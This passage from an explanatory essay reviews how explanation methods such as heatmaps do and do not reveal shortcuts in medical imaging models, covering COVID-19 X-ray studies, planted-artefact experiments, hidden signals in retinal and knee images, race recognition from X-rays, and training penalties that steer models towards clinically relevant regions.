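This study relied less on heatmaps. The team made them for a separate network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, which it did for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

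The team found another clue only by looking through the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could distinguish the two departments' images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### COVID-19 models and text markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and tested them on images from elsewhere. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76. The team expected fewer shortcuts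 in a second dataset, whose images all came from one region, but the AUC of models trained on it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Simpler models did no better on outside images. The gap also did not close when the team counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heatmaps to look for the cause. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, so this divergence from expert priorities gave the researchers something to investigate.

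Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. In one example, putting a marker from a negative image on a positive one cut the model's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. The model still gave a probability of nearly 99%, so it was also relying on other features of that image. Moving a patient's shoulders towards the top of the image raised the odds, which suggests that the models had learned how staff positioned patients at each source.

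Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explanations to examine a model before clinical use, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at every hospital, for example, a model could gain accuracy everywhere by recognising the patient's sex. Their study is better evidence for using the two checks together, because the drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong and the heatmaps suggested what it might be.

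### Generated images of skin lesions

A heatmap can highlight a mole without showing whether the model responded to its colour, its outline or the hairs across it. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it. The researchers used generative models to make counterfactuals, which are copies of an image altered so that a classifier gives a different answer. Dermatologists then described what had changed in the copies.

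Some of the changes were medically meaningful, such as different patterns of pigment in the lesion. Others affected the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which are poor reasons to suspect cancer. The generated images showed which features could change the model's answer, and the dermatologists judged whether those features should affect a diagnosis. A clinic can't estimate from these results how many patients would get a wrong answer because of the colour balance, since that depends on how often its photographs differ from the training images.

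Researchers have also generated chest X-rays to look for such faults. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), they checked whether a model associated a diagnosis with signs of treatment, such as a catheter. Three radiologists then looked for the same signs in the real X-rays.

Experts' knowledge helped in most of these cases, but the researchers were looking for faults and had time to read a whole model or alter images. None of the cases shows a clinician catching an error from the explanation of one patient's prediction. The cases also can't show how often people miss shortcuts, because unnoticed shortcuts don't get reported. Researchers measure that by planting a shortcut themselves, so that they know what the model relies on.

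### Experiments with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and to assess arthritis from knee X-rays. In some versions of the training data, they marked one class of images, such as hands of children before puberty, with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on this planted signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of the predictions into the marked class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

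They then compared the models' heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand, model relies on tag | Hand, model ignores tag | Knee, model relies on tag | Knee, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
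| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

All four methods highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when the model ignored it. On the knee images, SmoothGrad's results were almost the same in both cases. Guided BackProp, which responded little to random weights in the sanity checks, had the highest scores whether or not the model used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

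These scores are for images that contain the tag. A developer who doesn't suspect a tag might examine only images without one, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps that faulty and normal models produced for untagged images. For every method except Guided BackProp, the similarity on the X-ray tasks was between 0.32 and 0.39, which is weak by the team's rule of thumb, so the faulty models' heatmaps did look different. But a developer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The team concluded that the methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for.

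Their user study supports this conclusion. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty classifier with any kind of explanation. With heatmaps, their median rating was 3. Among those who were warned, the median with heatmaps was still 3, and only the group using a method called TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the prediction, so someone has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can detect it.

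People may not reject a model even when they can see its shortcut. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a classifier on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The heatmaps clearly picked out the backgrounds, yet users did not convincingly reject the model. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, because they know that a hospital tag has no medical meaning.

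Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) obtained more encouraging results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. They added an artefact to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark area across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the same artefacts in the same proportions, so the AUC rose as the models came to rely on them and was almost perfect when every positive image had one.

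They tested six explanation methods using two scores. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% the explanation marks as most important. The second compares explanations of the same image with and without the artefact. These should differ if the artefact changes the prediction. SHAP and Attri-Net, a model with built-in explanations that Sun's group had developed, did well. SHAP found the tag extremely well but struggled with the vertical lines, possibly because it scores an image in patches and a small tag fits inside one patch. Guided BackProp and GradCAM did poorly.

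The two studies are compatible because all four heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested rely on gradients, and gradient methods also did badly in Sun's experiment. Both of Sun's scores required images containing the artefact, so the results don't show that SHAP would alert someone who looks only at images without it. The experiment also included no human readers.

Their evidence on false alarms is less clear. They report that Guided BackProp's confounder sensitivity was about the same whether or not the training data contained the artefact, and they count this against the method. But they included only images in which adding the artefact changed the model's prediction. Even a model trained without tags was responding to the tag in those images, so highlighting it may have been accurate. Adebayo and colleagues provide better evidence of false alarms because they first confirmed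 that their normal models ignored the tag.

In *Attri-Net* (2024), a follow-up from Sun's group, an explanation of the model as a whole had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747 for a planted tag on the cardiomegaly task. The score fell to 0.002 after the researchers guided the model away from the tag during training, which suggests that the explanation reflected how much the model relied on the tag. Replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence, because such a group has more reason to look for failures.

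### Shortcuts in the expected place

An expert who looks for surprising explanations will miss a shortcut located where they expect the model's evidence to be. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show such a tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Its heatmap would highlight the affected side of the chest, as a radiologist would expect. The model could then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who doesn't have a tube yet. External validation might not reveal the problem, since other hospitals use chest tubes too.

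The asthma pattern could have escaped notice in a similar way. Any doctor would consider asthma relevant to pneumonia, so a list that ranked inputs only by importance would have looked plausible. The fault was visible because the rule gave the direction of the effect.

Other shortcuts have no particular location. Age and sex affect the appearance of the whole chest, and *MIMM-X* (2025) deliberately linked both to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-ray training data. It then tested several training methods meant to stop the model from using these links. With most of them, a patient's age or sex could still be predicted from the internal features the model used for its diagnosis with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A heatmap of such a model might highlight the lungs without showing that the model was partly responding to age. A heatmap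 might also fail to show the use of the hospital signal that Zech's network could find in most regions of an X-ray.

People can also design explanations that hide which inputs a model uses. Jin and colleagues, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite an experiment with 47 law students in which such explanations increased the students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

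### Sound models that look wrong

Experts can also object to a model that has nothing wrong with it. Sometimes the heatmap is wrong, as when it highlights a tag the model ignores. In other cases, the explanation is accurate and the model suits its purpose, but the expert has a different purpose in mind. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers, although it needs repair before it can guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatic patients do die less often under that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

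The pneumonia model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero. A literal zero makes no medical sense, but the dataset used it when nobody had run the test or when the result was assumed to be normal. Caruana and colleagues think doctors tended not to order the test for patients who seemed healthy, so a zero carried information about a doctor's impression of the patient. The model could use that information safely until a hospital began to test everyone.

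### How much suspicion is reasonable

Suppose a hospital is considering 100 imaging models, of which 20 rely on a serious shortcut. The explanations highlight something unexpected for 12 of those 20 and for 24 of the 80 sound models, because of false alarms and harmless substitute inputs. These numbers are invented because the similarity scores in the planted-shortcut studies can't be converted into rates.

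Of the 36 models with implausible explanations, 12 are faulty, so an implausible explanation raises the probability of a serious shortcut from 20% to 33%. That is too low to justify discarding the model, but high enough to justify testing the feature the explanation highlights. If the feature is a text marker, a developer can swap or remove it, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Collecting more heatmaps is a poor alternative, because a method that highlights a tag the model doesn't use may do so for every patient.

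Of the 64 models with plausible explanations, 8 are faulty, so a plausible explanation lowers the probability of a serious shortcut from 20% to 12.5%. The probability falls this far only if shortcuts tend to be in places that experts find surprising. If more of them resemble the chest tube, and only 7 of the 20 faulty models have implausible explanations, then 13 of the 69 models with plausible explanations are faulty. The probability of a serious shortcut is then about 19%, almost the same as before anyone looked at the explanation.

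## Divergence that points to new medical signals

A model restricted to the inputs experts already consider important can't show them an input they have overlooked. This is the main argument against requiring models to agree with experts. The chance of finding overlooked inputs is also one reason some people want explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate over explainability, quotes the hope that correlations found through explanations will turn out to be real, previously unknown biomedical relationships.

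The argument is slightly too strong, because experts could still learn from a model restricted to familiar inputs how much weight to give them. Letting a model use other inputs can lead to a discovery only if the label it learns from records something other than the experts' own judgement and the pattern it finds holds in new patients. Someone also has to work out what the pattern is, or experts will learn only that it exists.

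### Tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade a breast cancer by whether its cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei are and how many are dividing. The grade doesn't include the stroma, the supporting tissue between the cancer cells. In 2011, Beck and colleagues at Stanford published a model that used both the cancer cells and the stroma. Their software took 6,642 measurements from microscope images of each tumour, and the model learned which of them predicted survival.

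The images came from 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver. The model's score was strongly associated with survival in both groups, even after the researchers accounted for the clinical, pathological and molecular factors that doctors already used. Three measurements of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the model's measurements of the cancer cells were.

A plausibility score based on the grading criteria would have counted the model's use of stroma as a mistake. The choice of training label made the finding possible, since a model trained to reproduce pathologists' grades would have gained little from using tissue that the grade leaves out. The researchers could also identify which measurements mattered because they had defined every one in advance, but this limited the search to features someone had thought to measure. A deep neural network avoids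 that limit by learning its own features from the raw image, but it doesn't provide a list of named measurements.

### Heart risk in photographs of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. On new patients from the same two sources, the networks estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. They also estimated systolic blood pressure to within about 11 mmHg, compared with about 15 for guessing the average every time. The researchers wrote that people had not thought these risk factors were present or measurable in such photographs.

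Clinics already know their patients' sex, so predicting it has no direct medical use, but it shows that the photographs contain information specialists weren't reading. Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events, which would be more useful. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted such an event within five years.

| Information used | AUC |
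|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index | 0.72 |
| The same five factors and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph alone did almost as well as the risk calculator, but adding it to the calculator did not help. The network may have been estimating age, blood pressure and smoking from the photograph, in which case the photograph substitutes for facts the doctor already has. Only 105 of the patients in this test had a cardiac event, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. A later preprint, *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022), claims that a model using retinal images with age, sex and ethnicity was up to 12% more accurate than a score based on the Framingham equations,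 another standard risk calculator. The largest gain was in the patients at highest risk.

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) tested for this kind of indirect prediction in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using retinal images from 3,000 Qatar Biobank participants. Their model for testosterone levels turned out to be predicting sex. Age and sex also influenced the blood pressure predictions but did not fully account for them. Without this check, someone might have reported that testosterone leaves a visible trace in the retina.

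### Finding the feature behind the prediction

Poplin and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the source of the predictions. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 heatmaps for each risk factor without knowing which factor a heatmap was for. They found that 98% of the heatmaps for systolic blood pressure and 95% of those for age highlighted blood vessels. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted vessels. For body mass index, 99% had no specific focus.

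Poplin and colleagues found it encouraging that their heatmaps highlighted blood vessels, and a recent review, *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, recommends heatmaps to ensure that a model is using biologically plausible structures. But Poplin's heatmaps came from separate networks that were smaller and less powerful than the ones that produced the main results, so they may not show what the better networks relied on. Even an accurate heatmap would not show which property of the vessels the network used.

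Later work on sex prediction did not point to a single part of the eye. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) was right for 86.5% of images from the UK Biobank and 78.6% of images from elsewhere. The fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, was important to its predictions. The same review describes a model by Munk and colleagues for which the optic disc was important. Both structures may differ between men and women, and different networks may use different ones.

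Replicating the original result also took time. In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet reproduced the AUC of 0.97. A few days later, Gerrits and colleagues published the same figure for their Qatari participants, which showed that the signal was real in a second population before anyone had identified it.

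In 2023, Delavari and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from retinal images, studied its heatmaps and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of the 14 were statistically significant on a separate set of images, and five of those nine held up on another new set. On average, for example, men's eyes had longer and more branched vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose ability to tell the sexes apart improved significantly from chance level.

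The second test was needed because a list of 14 guesses will often produce a false success. If none of the differences were real and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%, assuming independent tests. *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* supports using heatmaps to generate hypotheses but compares the same risk to the data dredging of early genetics research, when scientists searched large datasets and reported whatever turned up.

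### Knee X-rays and unexplained pain

Doctors judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. The grade predicts pain poorly, as some patients with badly damaged joints have little pain and some with a grade of 0 have a lot. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and researchers have often attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the grade dates from the 1950s and its developers studied white British patients, so it might miss causes of pain inside the knee.

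American researchers tested this in 2021 by training a network to predict each patient's reported pain directly from the X-ray. They trained it on images from 2,877 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study at five sites, and tested it on another 1,295. Patients had rated their pain on a scale from 0 (extreme) to 100 (none). The network explained 16% of the variation in these scores and the standard grade explained 10%, so both left most of it unexplained.

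The difference was much larger for the racial gap. Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. Among patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the income and education gaps than the grade did.

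The researchers tested whether the network had merely combined familiar features in a new way by comparing its score with 19 features that radiologists record, including the grade. Together these features accounted for 73% of the variation in the score, but the score predicted pain just as well after the researchers adjusted for them. This suggests that the network had found something else. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because radiologists had recorded most of the features only for participants who developed osteoarthritis at some point, and the researchers assumed that everyone else had none of them. Some of the apparently new signal could therefore come from mild forms of known features that nobody had recorded.

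A heatmap that the researchers presented as typical highlighted the joint space and the area around it, which is where an orthopaedic surgeon would look. But the network used different information from that area than a surgeon would, and the researchers could not identify what it was.

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained another network to predict pain using X-rays from the same study. It accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. It identified 56% of the 710 knees that had substantial pain despite a grade of 0, but it also raised many false alarms. When Hill and colleagues set it to detect scores below 90 across all knees, it caught 62% of the painful ones and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. They too left it to future research to determine what the network was detecting.

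Hill and colleagues argue that the amount of pain a network can predict from an X-ray sets a minimum for how much of the pain comes from the structure of the knee. Their argument holds only if the network is using the knee's structure. An X-ray also reveals something about a patient's weight and age, which a network could use to predict pain. The earlier team adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and several other characteristics, and its network's score still predicted pain, though somewhat less strongly.

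### What the label allows a model to learn

Both knee networks learned from patients' reports, but many others learn from radiologists' grades. *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee* describes one of these and acknowledges that a network can only be as good as the grading system it learns from.

The reason lies in what training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model to minimise its squared error. The best possible model then gives, for an image $x$, the average label of all patients whose images look like $x$:

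$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x\,]$$

The best prediction is the average grade radiologists would give if the label $Y$ is a radiologist's grade, and the average pain of patients with similar knees if $Y$ is the patient's pain score.

Suppose some knees have a small bone change that radiologists ignore. Patients with it have an average pain score of 70, and otherwise similar patients without it have an average of 90. Radiologists give both groups a grade of 1. A model trained on the grades should predict 1 for both, so detecting the bone change doesn't improve its predictions. A model trained on pain has to detect the change to predict well, because it should predict 70 for patients who have it and 90 for those who don't.

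A model trained on experts' labels can still be better than an individual expert. If three radiologists grade the same knee 1, 2 and 3, a model trained on thousands of such readings may grade it 2 every time, which is more consistent than any of them. It might also grade knees faster and in places without a radiologist. But it can't correct a fault that all the radiologists share. If the Kellgren-Lawrence grade misses a source of pain, a model trained on those grades will tend to miss it too.

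Expert labels were useful even in the 2021 knee study. The researchers trained the network to predict the 19 radiological features as well as the pain score, to guide it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Pain remained the main target, so the network could depart from the experts' features wherever that improved its prediction.

*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* claims that a model trained on labels can only find what experts have defined in advance. That criticism is fair for models trained on grades, but not for those trained on pain or survival, which can be recorded without knowing their causes. The paper's alternative is to have software look for patterns in unlabeled images. One such approach, anomaly detection, marks whatever looks unlike a healthy eye. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers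 Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues reviewed its use in retinal disease. They found that it could identify established signs of disease, especially those with strong contrast and clear edges, but that discovering new signs was still a hope for the future.

Outcomes are not always better labels than expert opinions. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was trained on deaths rather than expert opinions, but those deaths depended on who had received intensive care.

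### Recognising race from an X-ray

Some hidden signals are real and hold at other hospitals, but a model may do harm by using them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to do from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, 0.87 or higher on external chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

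The team treated race as a social category rather than a biological one, and looked for ordinary differences between the groups that might explain how the networks could predict race. Body mass index and breast density were each weak predictors on their own, with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.54. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still performed well when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image to hide bone density, or trained them on images from a single hospital location or type of scanner.

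No part of the image seemed to be essential. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted made the predictions worse, but they were still better than chance. When the researchers filtered out all but the fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network could still predict race from it. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

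These networks recognised race because the researchers trained them to do it. The study does not show that a network trained to detect pneumonia will use the same information, and Gichoya and colleagues state that they did not establish any new disparities in performance. Their concern rests partly on other work, including *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that chest X-ray models were consistently more likely to miss disease in under-served groups. This could happen without the models recognising race, for example if the groups differ in how ill they are when they have the X-ray. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) explains that race recognition might still be involved, because a model is likely to use signs of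 race as a shortcut if they are easier to extract from an image than signs of disease.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients have X-rays that show the same faint shadow, and 100 patients in each group have a certain disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the white patients but only 60 of the Black patients, and a developer uses these diagnoses as labels. A model that can't recognise race will give everyone a risk of 7.5%. One that can recognise it will give white patients 9% and Black patients 6%. The second model will match the records better, although the true risk is 10% for both groups and its error is larger for Black patients. It will also appear better in tests at another hospital if doctors there miss diagnoses in the same pattern.

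A radiologist checking the explanations would probably not notice the signal, because it has no particular location and isn't visible in the image. Radiologists also often don't know the patient's race, so they can't compare the result with it. Removing the signal seems close to impossible for the same reasons. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, which requires datasets that record them. In the example, those tests would still miss the problem if they used the same diagnoses as the standard. The developer would need a better label, such as the result of a follow-up scan for every patient.

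The ability to recognise race also complicates the knee study. If a network can infer race from a knee X-ray, it could give Black patients worse pain scores only because Black patients in the training data reported more pain. Adjusting for its score would then shrink the racial gap without revealing any cause inside the knee. The score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial group. The network was therefore doing more than recognising race, but these results don't show how much of the 43% came from causes inside the knee.

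In another experiment in the same study, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they reported more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on the same number of patients from a diverse group averaged 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the diversity of the training data, which would let the network learn painful features that are more common in Black patients' knees. Some of the difference could also come from recognising race, but that would not explain the share of the gap accounted for by the network trained without Black patients.

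### What a new signal needs before it changes practice

A new signal first has to be confirmed in other patients. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that machine learning tends to find solutions that fit one group of patients and may fail in the wider population. The knee researchers addressed this by repeatedly training the network on four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the remaining one. On average, the network accounted for 13% of the variation in pain at the site it had not seen, still more than the standard grade did. But all five sites followed the same study protocol, and Hill and colleagues used the same study too, so the agreement between the two teams is weak evidence about patients elsewhere.

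If the feature can be described, other researchers can measure it without the original model, and a clinician can check whether a particular patient has it. A description also makes it easier to find out whether the signal is a proxy for something else, as testosterone was for sex in the Qatari images. When nobody can describe the feature, a hospital can still treat the model's score like a laboratory test and study how well it works, but it would have to repeat the study whenever a new scanner or a different group of patients might change what the score means.

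A biological mechanism makes a signal more credible, but it can't replace a trial. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites two cases in which a convincing mechanism misled doctors. Doctors expected antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, to protect patients after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they expected this to prevent recurrence, until a series of trials showed that the theory was wrong. People can easily think of a mechanism for a feature they have already found, so a mechanism proposed afterwards deserves less weight than one that predicted the feature.

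According to *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data*, predictive models on their own also give unreliable biomarkers, because some of the patterns they find come from confounding or from how researchers selected the patients. A signal that isn't a cause can still help sort patients by risk, as long as the sorting is accurate.

A new signal also has to benefit patients more than what doctors can already do. Poplin and colleagues suggest that retinal photographs could help when the information for a risk calculator is missing. They mention a cardiology registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had complete data, mostly because nobody had measured their cholesterol. But in their own results, five risk factors that require no blood test predicted cardiac events about as well as the full calculator. A clinic without cholesterol results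 would therefore have to compare the retinal camera with a blood pressure cuff and scales. The camera might still be worthwhile for patients who are already having their eyes photographed, for example to screen for diabetic eye disease.

For knee patients, the possible benefit is access to surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that made patients eligible for a knee replacement if they had severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Among Black patients, 11% of knees qualified when the researchers measured osteoarthritis severity by the standard grade, and 22% qualified when they used the network's score, although the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. They describe this analysis as speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the newly eligible patients would do well. Researchers could test whether these patients benefit by randomly assigning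 people with severe pain, a mild grade and a severe network score to surgery or other treatment. If surgery relieved their pain no better, the score would still reflect a real sign of pain, but surgeons would have no reason to operate because of it.

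## Training models to rely on what clinicians rely on

Suppose a chest X-ray model relies on a text marker in the corner of the image, and its heatmap correctly highlights the marker. Radiologists object, and this time they are right. The developer can raise the agreement score either by retraining the model to use the lungs or by leaving the model alone and changing the heatmap to highlight the lungs.

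Jin and colleagues separate three cases in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* If the developer keeps the explanation method fixed and trains the model so that its explanations agree with experts' expectations, the model may learn features more like the ones experts use and make fewer errors. If the developer keeps the model fixed and adjusts or selects the explanation method, the predictions don't change, but more of the wrong ones come with a plausible explanation. If the developer trains both together, agreement can rise for either reason, and the agreement score can't be used to tell which.

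When a model misses a patient's pneumonia, only a change to the model can correct the prediction. A better-looking heatmap doesn't help that patient. So when a developer has trained both the model and its heatmaps, patients benefit from the change to the model. Measuring that change requires testing the model's predictions and which inputs it relies on.

### A penalty for using the wrong region

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how wrong the predictions are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

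$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term, which is standard, is large when the model gives a low probability $\hat y_{nk}$ to the correct class $k$ of image $n$ (the label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked pixel $d$ of that image as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel's value $x_{nd}$. The last term is also standard and keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

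The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much accuracy on the training data the developer will give up to make the model rely on the right inputs. Suppose a model that uses the text marker has a prediction loss of 0.10 and an unweighted penalty of 0.002, while a model that uses only the lungs has a prediction loss of 0.20 and no penalty. With $\lambda_1 = 10$ the totals are 0.12 and 0.20, so training favours the marker. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$ they are 2.10 and 0.20, so training favours the lungs. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two terms similar in size, which was 1000 in most of their experiments.

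They tested the penalty on small artificial problems. In one problem, two rules each classified every image correctly, and without the penalty the model always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Penalising the corners made it learn the other rule. This took as few as 50 marked images, 0.2% of the data, if every training batch included some of them. In another problem, a grey patch on each image of a handwritten digit showed which digit it was during training but not during testing. Without the penalty, accuracy on the test digits was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. The penalty overcame the problem.

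Experts can also help without marking inputs in advance. Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalising each new one for using the inputs that earlier ones had relied on most. A clinician could then choose among several accurate models that rely on different inputs.

The penalty applies only outside the relevant region because nobody knows how large the response inside it should be. *CAMAL* (2026) points out that such penalties can't recover evidence the model has missed inside the region. For example, a model that uses only one edge of a tumour incurs no penalty.

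A more serious weakness is that the derivative describes only tiny changes to a pixel. A model might barely respond when the marker gets slightly brighter, yet change its answer when someone removes the marker. In that case, the training has changed the model's explanation more than its reliance on the marker.

### Named concepts, directions and removed inputs

A concept-based model first predicts named clinical findings, then uses only those findings to reach its answer. A glioma model, for example, might estimate whether the tumour takes up contrast, contains dead tissue and has swelling around it, then calculate the grade from those three estimates. If the model misses the contrast uptake, a doctor can correct that finding and get a new grade.

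A drawback is that the model can't use information missing from the list. The network that predicted knee pain in 2021 used information beyond the 19 features radiologists record, which a model restricted to those features would have missed. The list also may not describe everything the model uses. If the first stage passes on a score such as 0.73 instead of a yes or no, small differences in the score can carry other information about the image.

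Clinicians may know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A developer can require that the predicted risk $f$ never falls as a harmful exposure $x_j$ rises:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every patient}$$

For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the rule is that having the condition can't lower the predicted risk. Suppose 8% of a hospital's pneumonia patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of otherwise similar patients without it. The constrained model can't reproduce this difference, so it will give both groups about the same risk. That is safer than treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't show how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care. The model might also learn the same pattern through another input, such as a prescription for an inhaler.

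Directional constraints also depend on the clinician being right about the direction across the input's whole range. Both very low and very high potassium are dangerous, so a rule that risk must rise with potassium would prevent the model from assigning a higher risk to very low levels than to normal ones.

The bluntest method is to remove the input. The model then can't use it directly, but it can still use other inputs that carry the same information, just as the X-ray networks could recognise a hospital from almost any part of the image. Ross and colleagues prefer to penalise the model for relying on the input, because experts' markings may be imprecise and the model can still use a penalised input if it turns out to matter.

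### Accuracy on data like the training data

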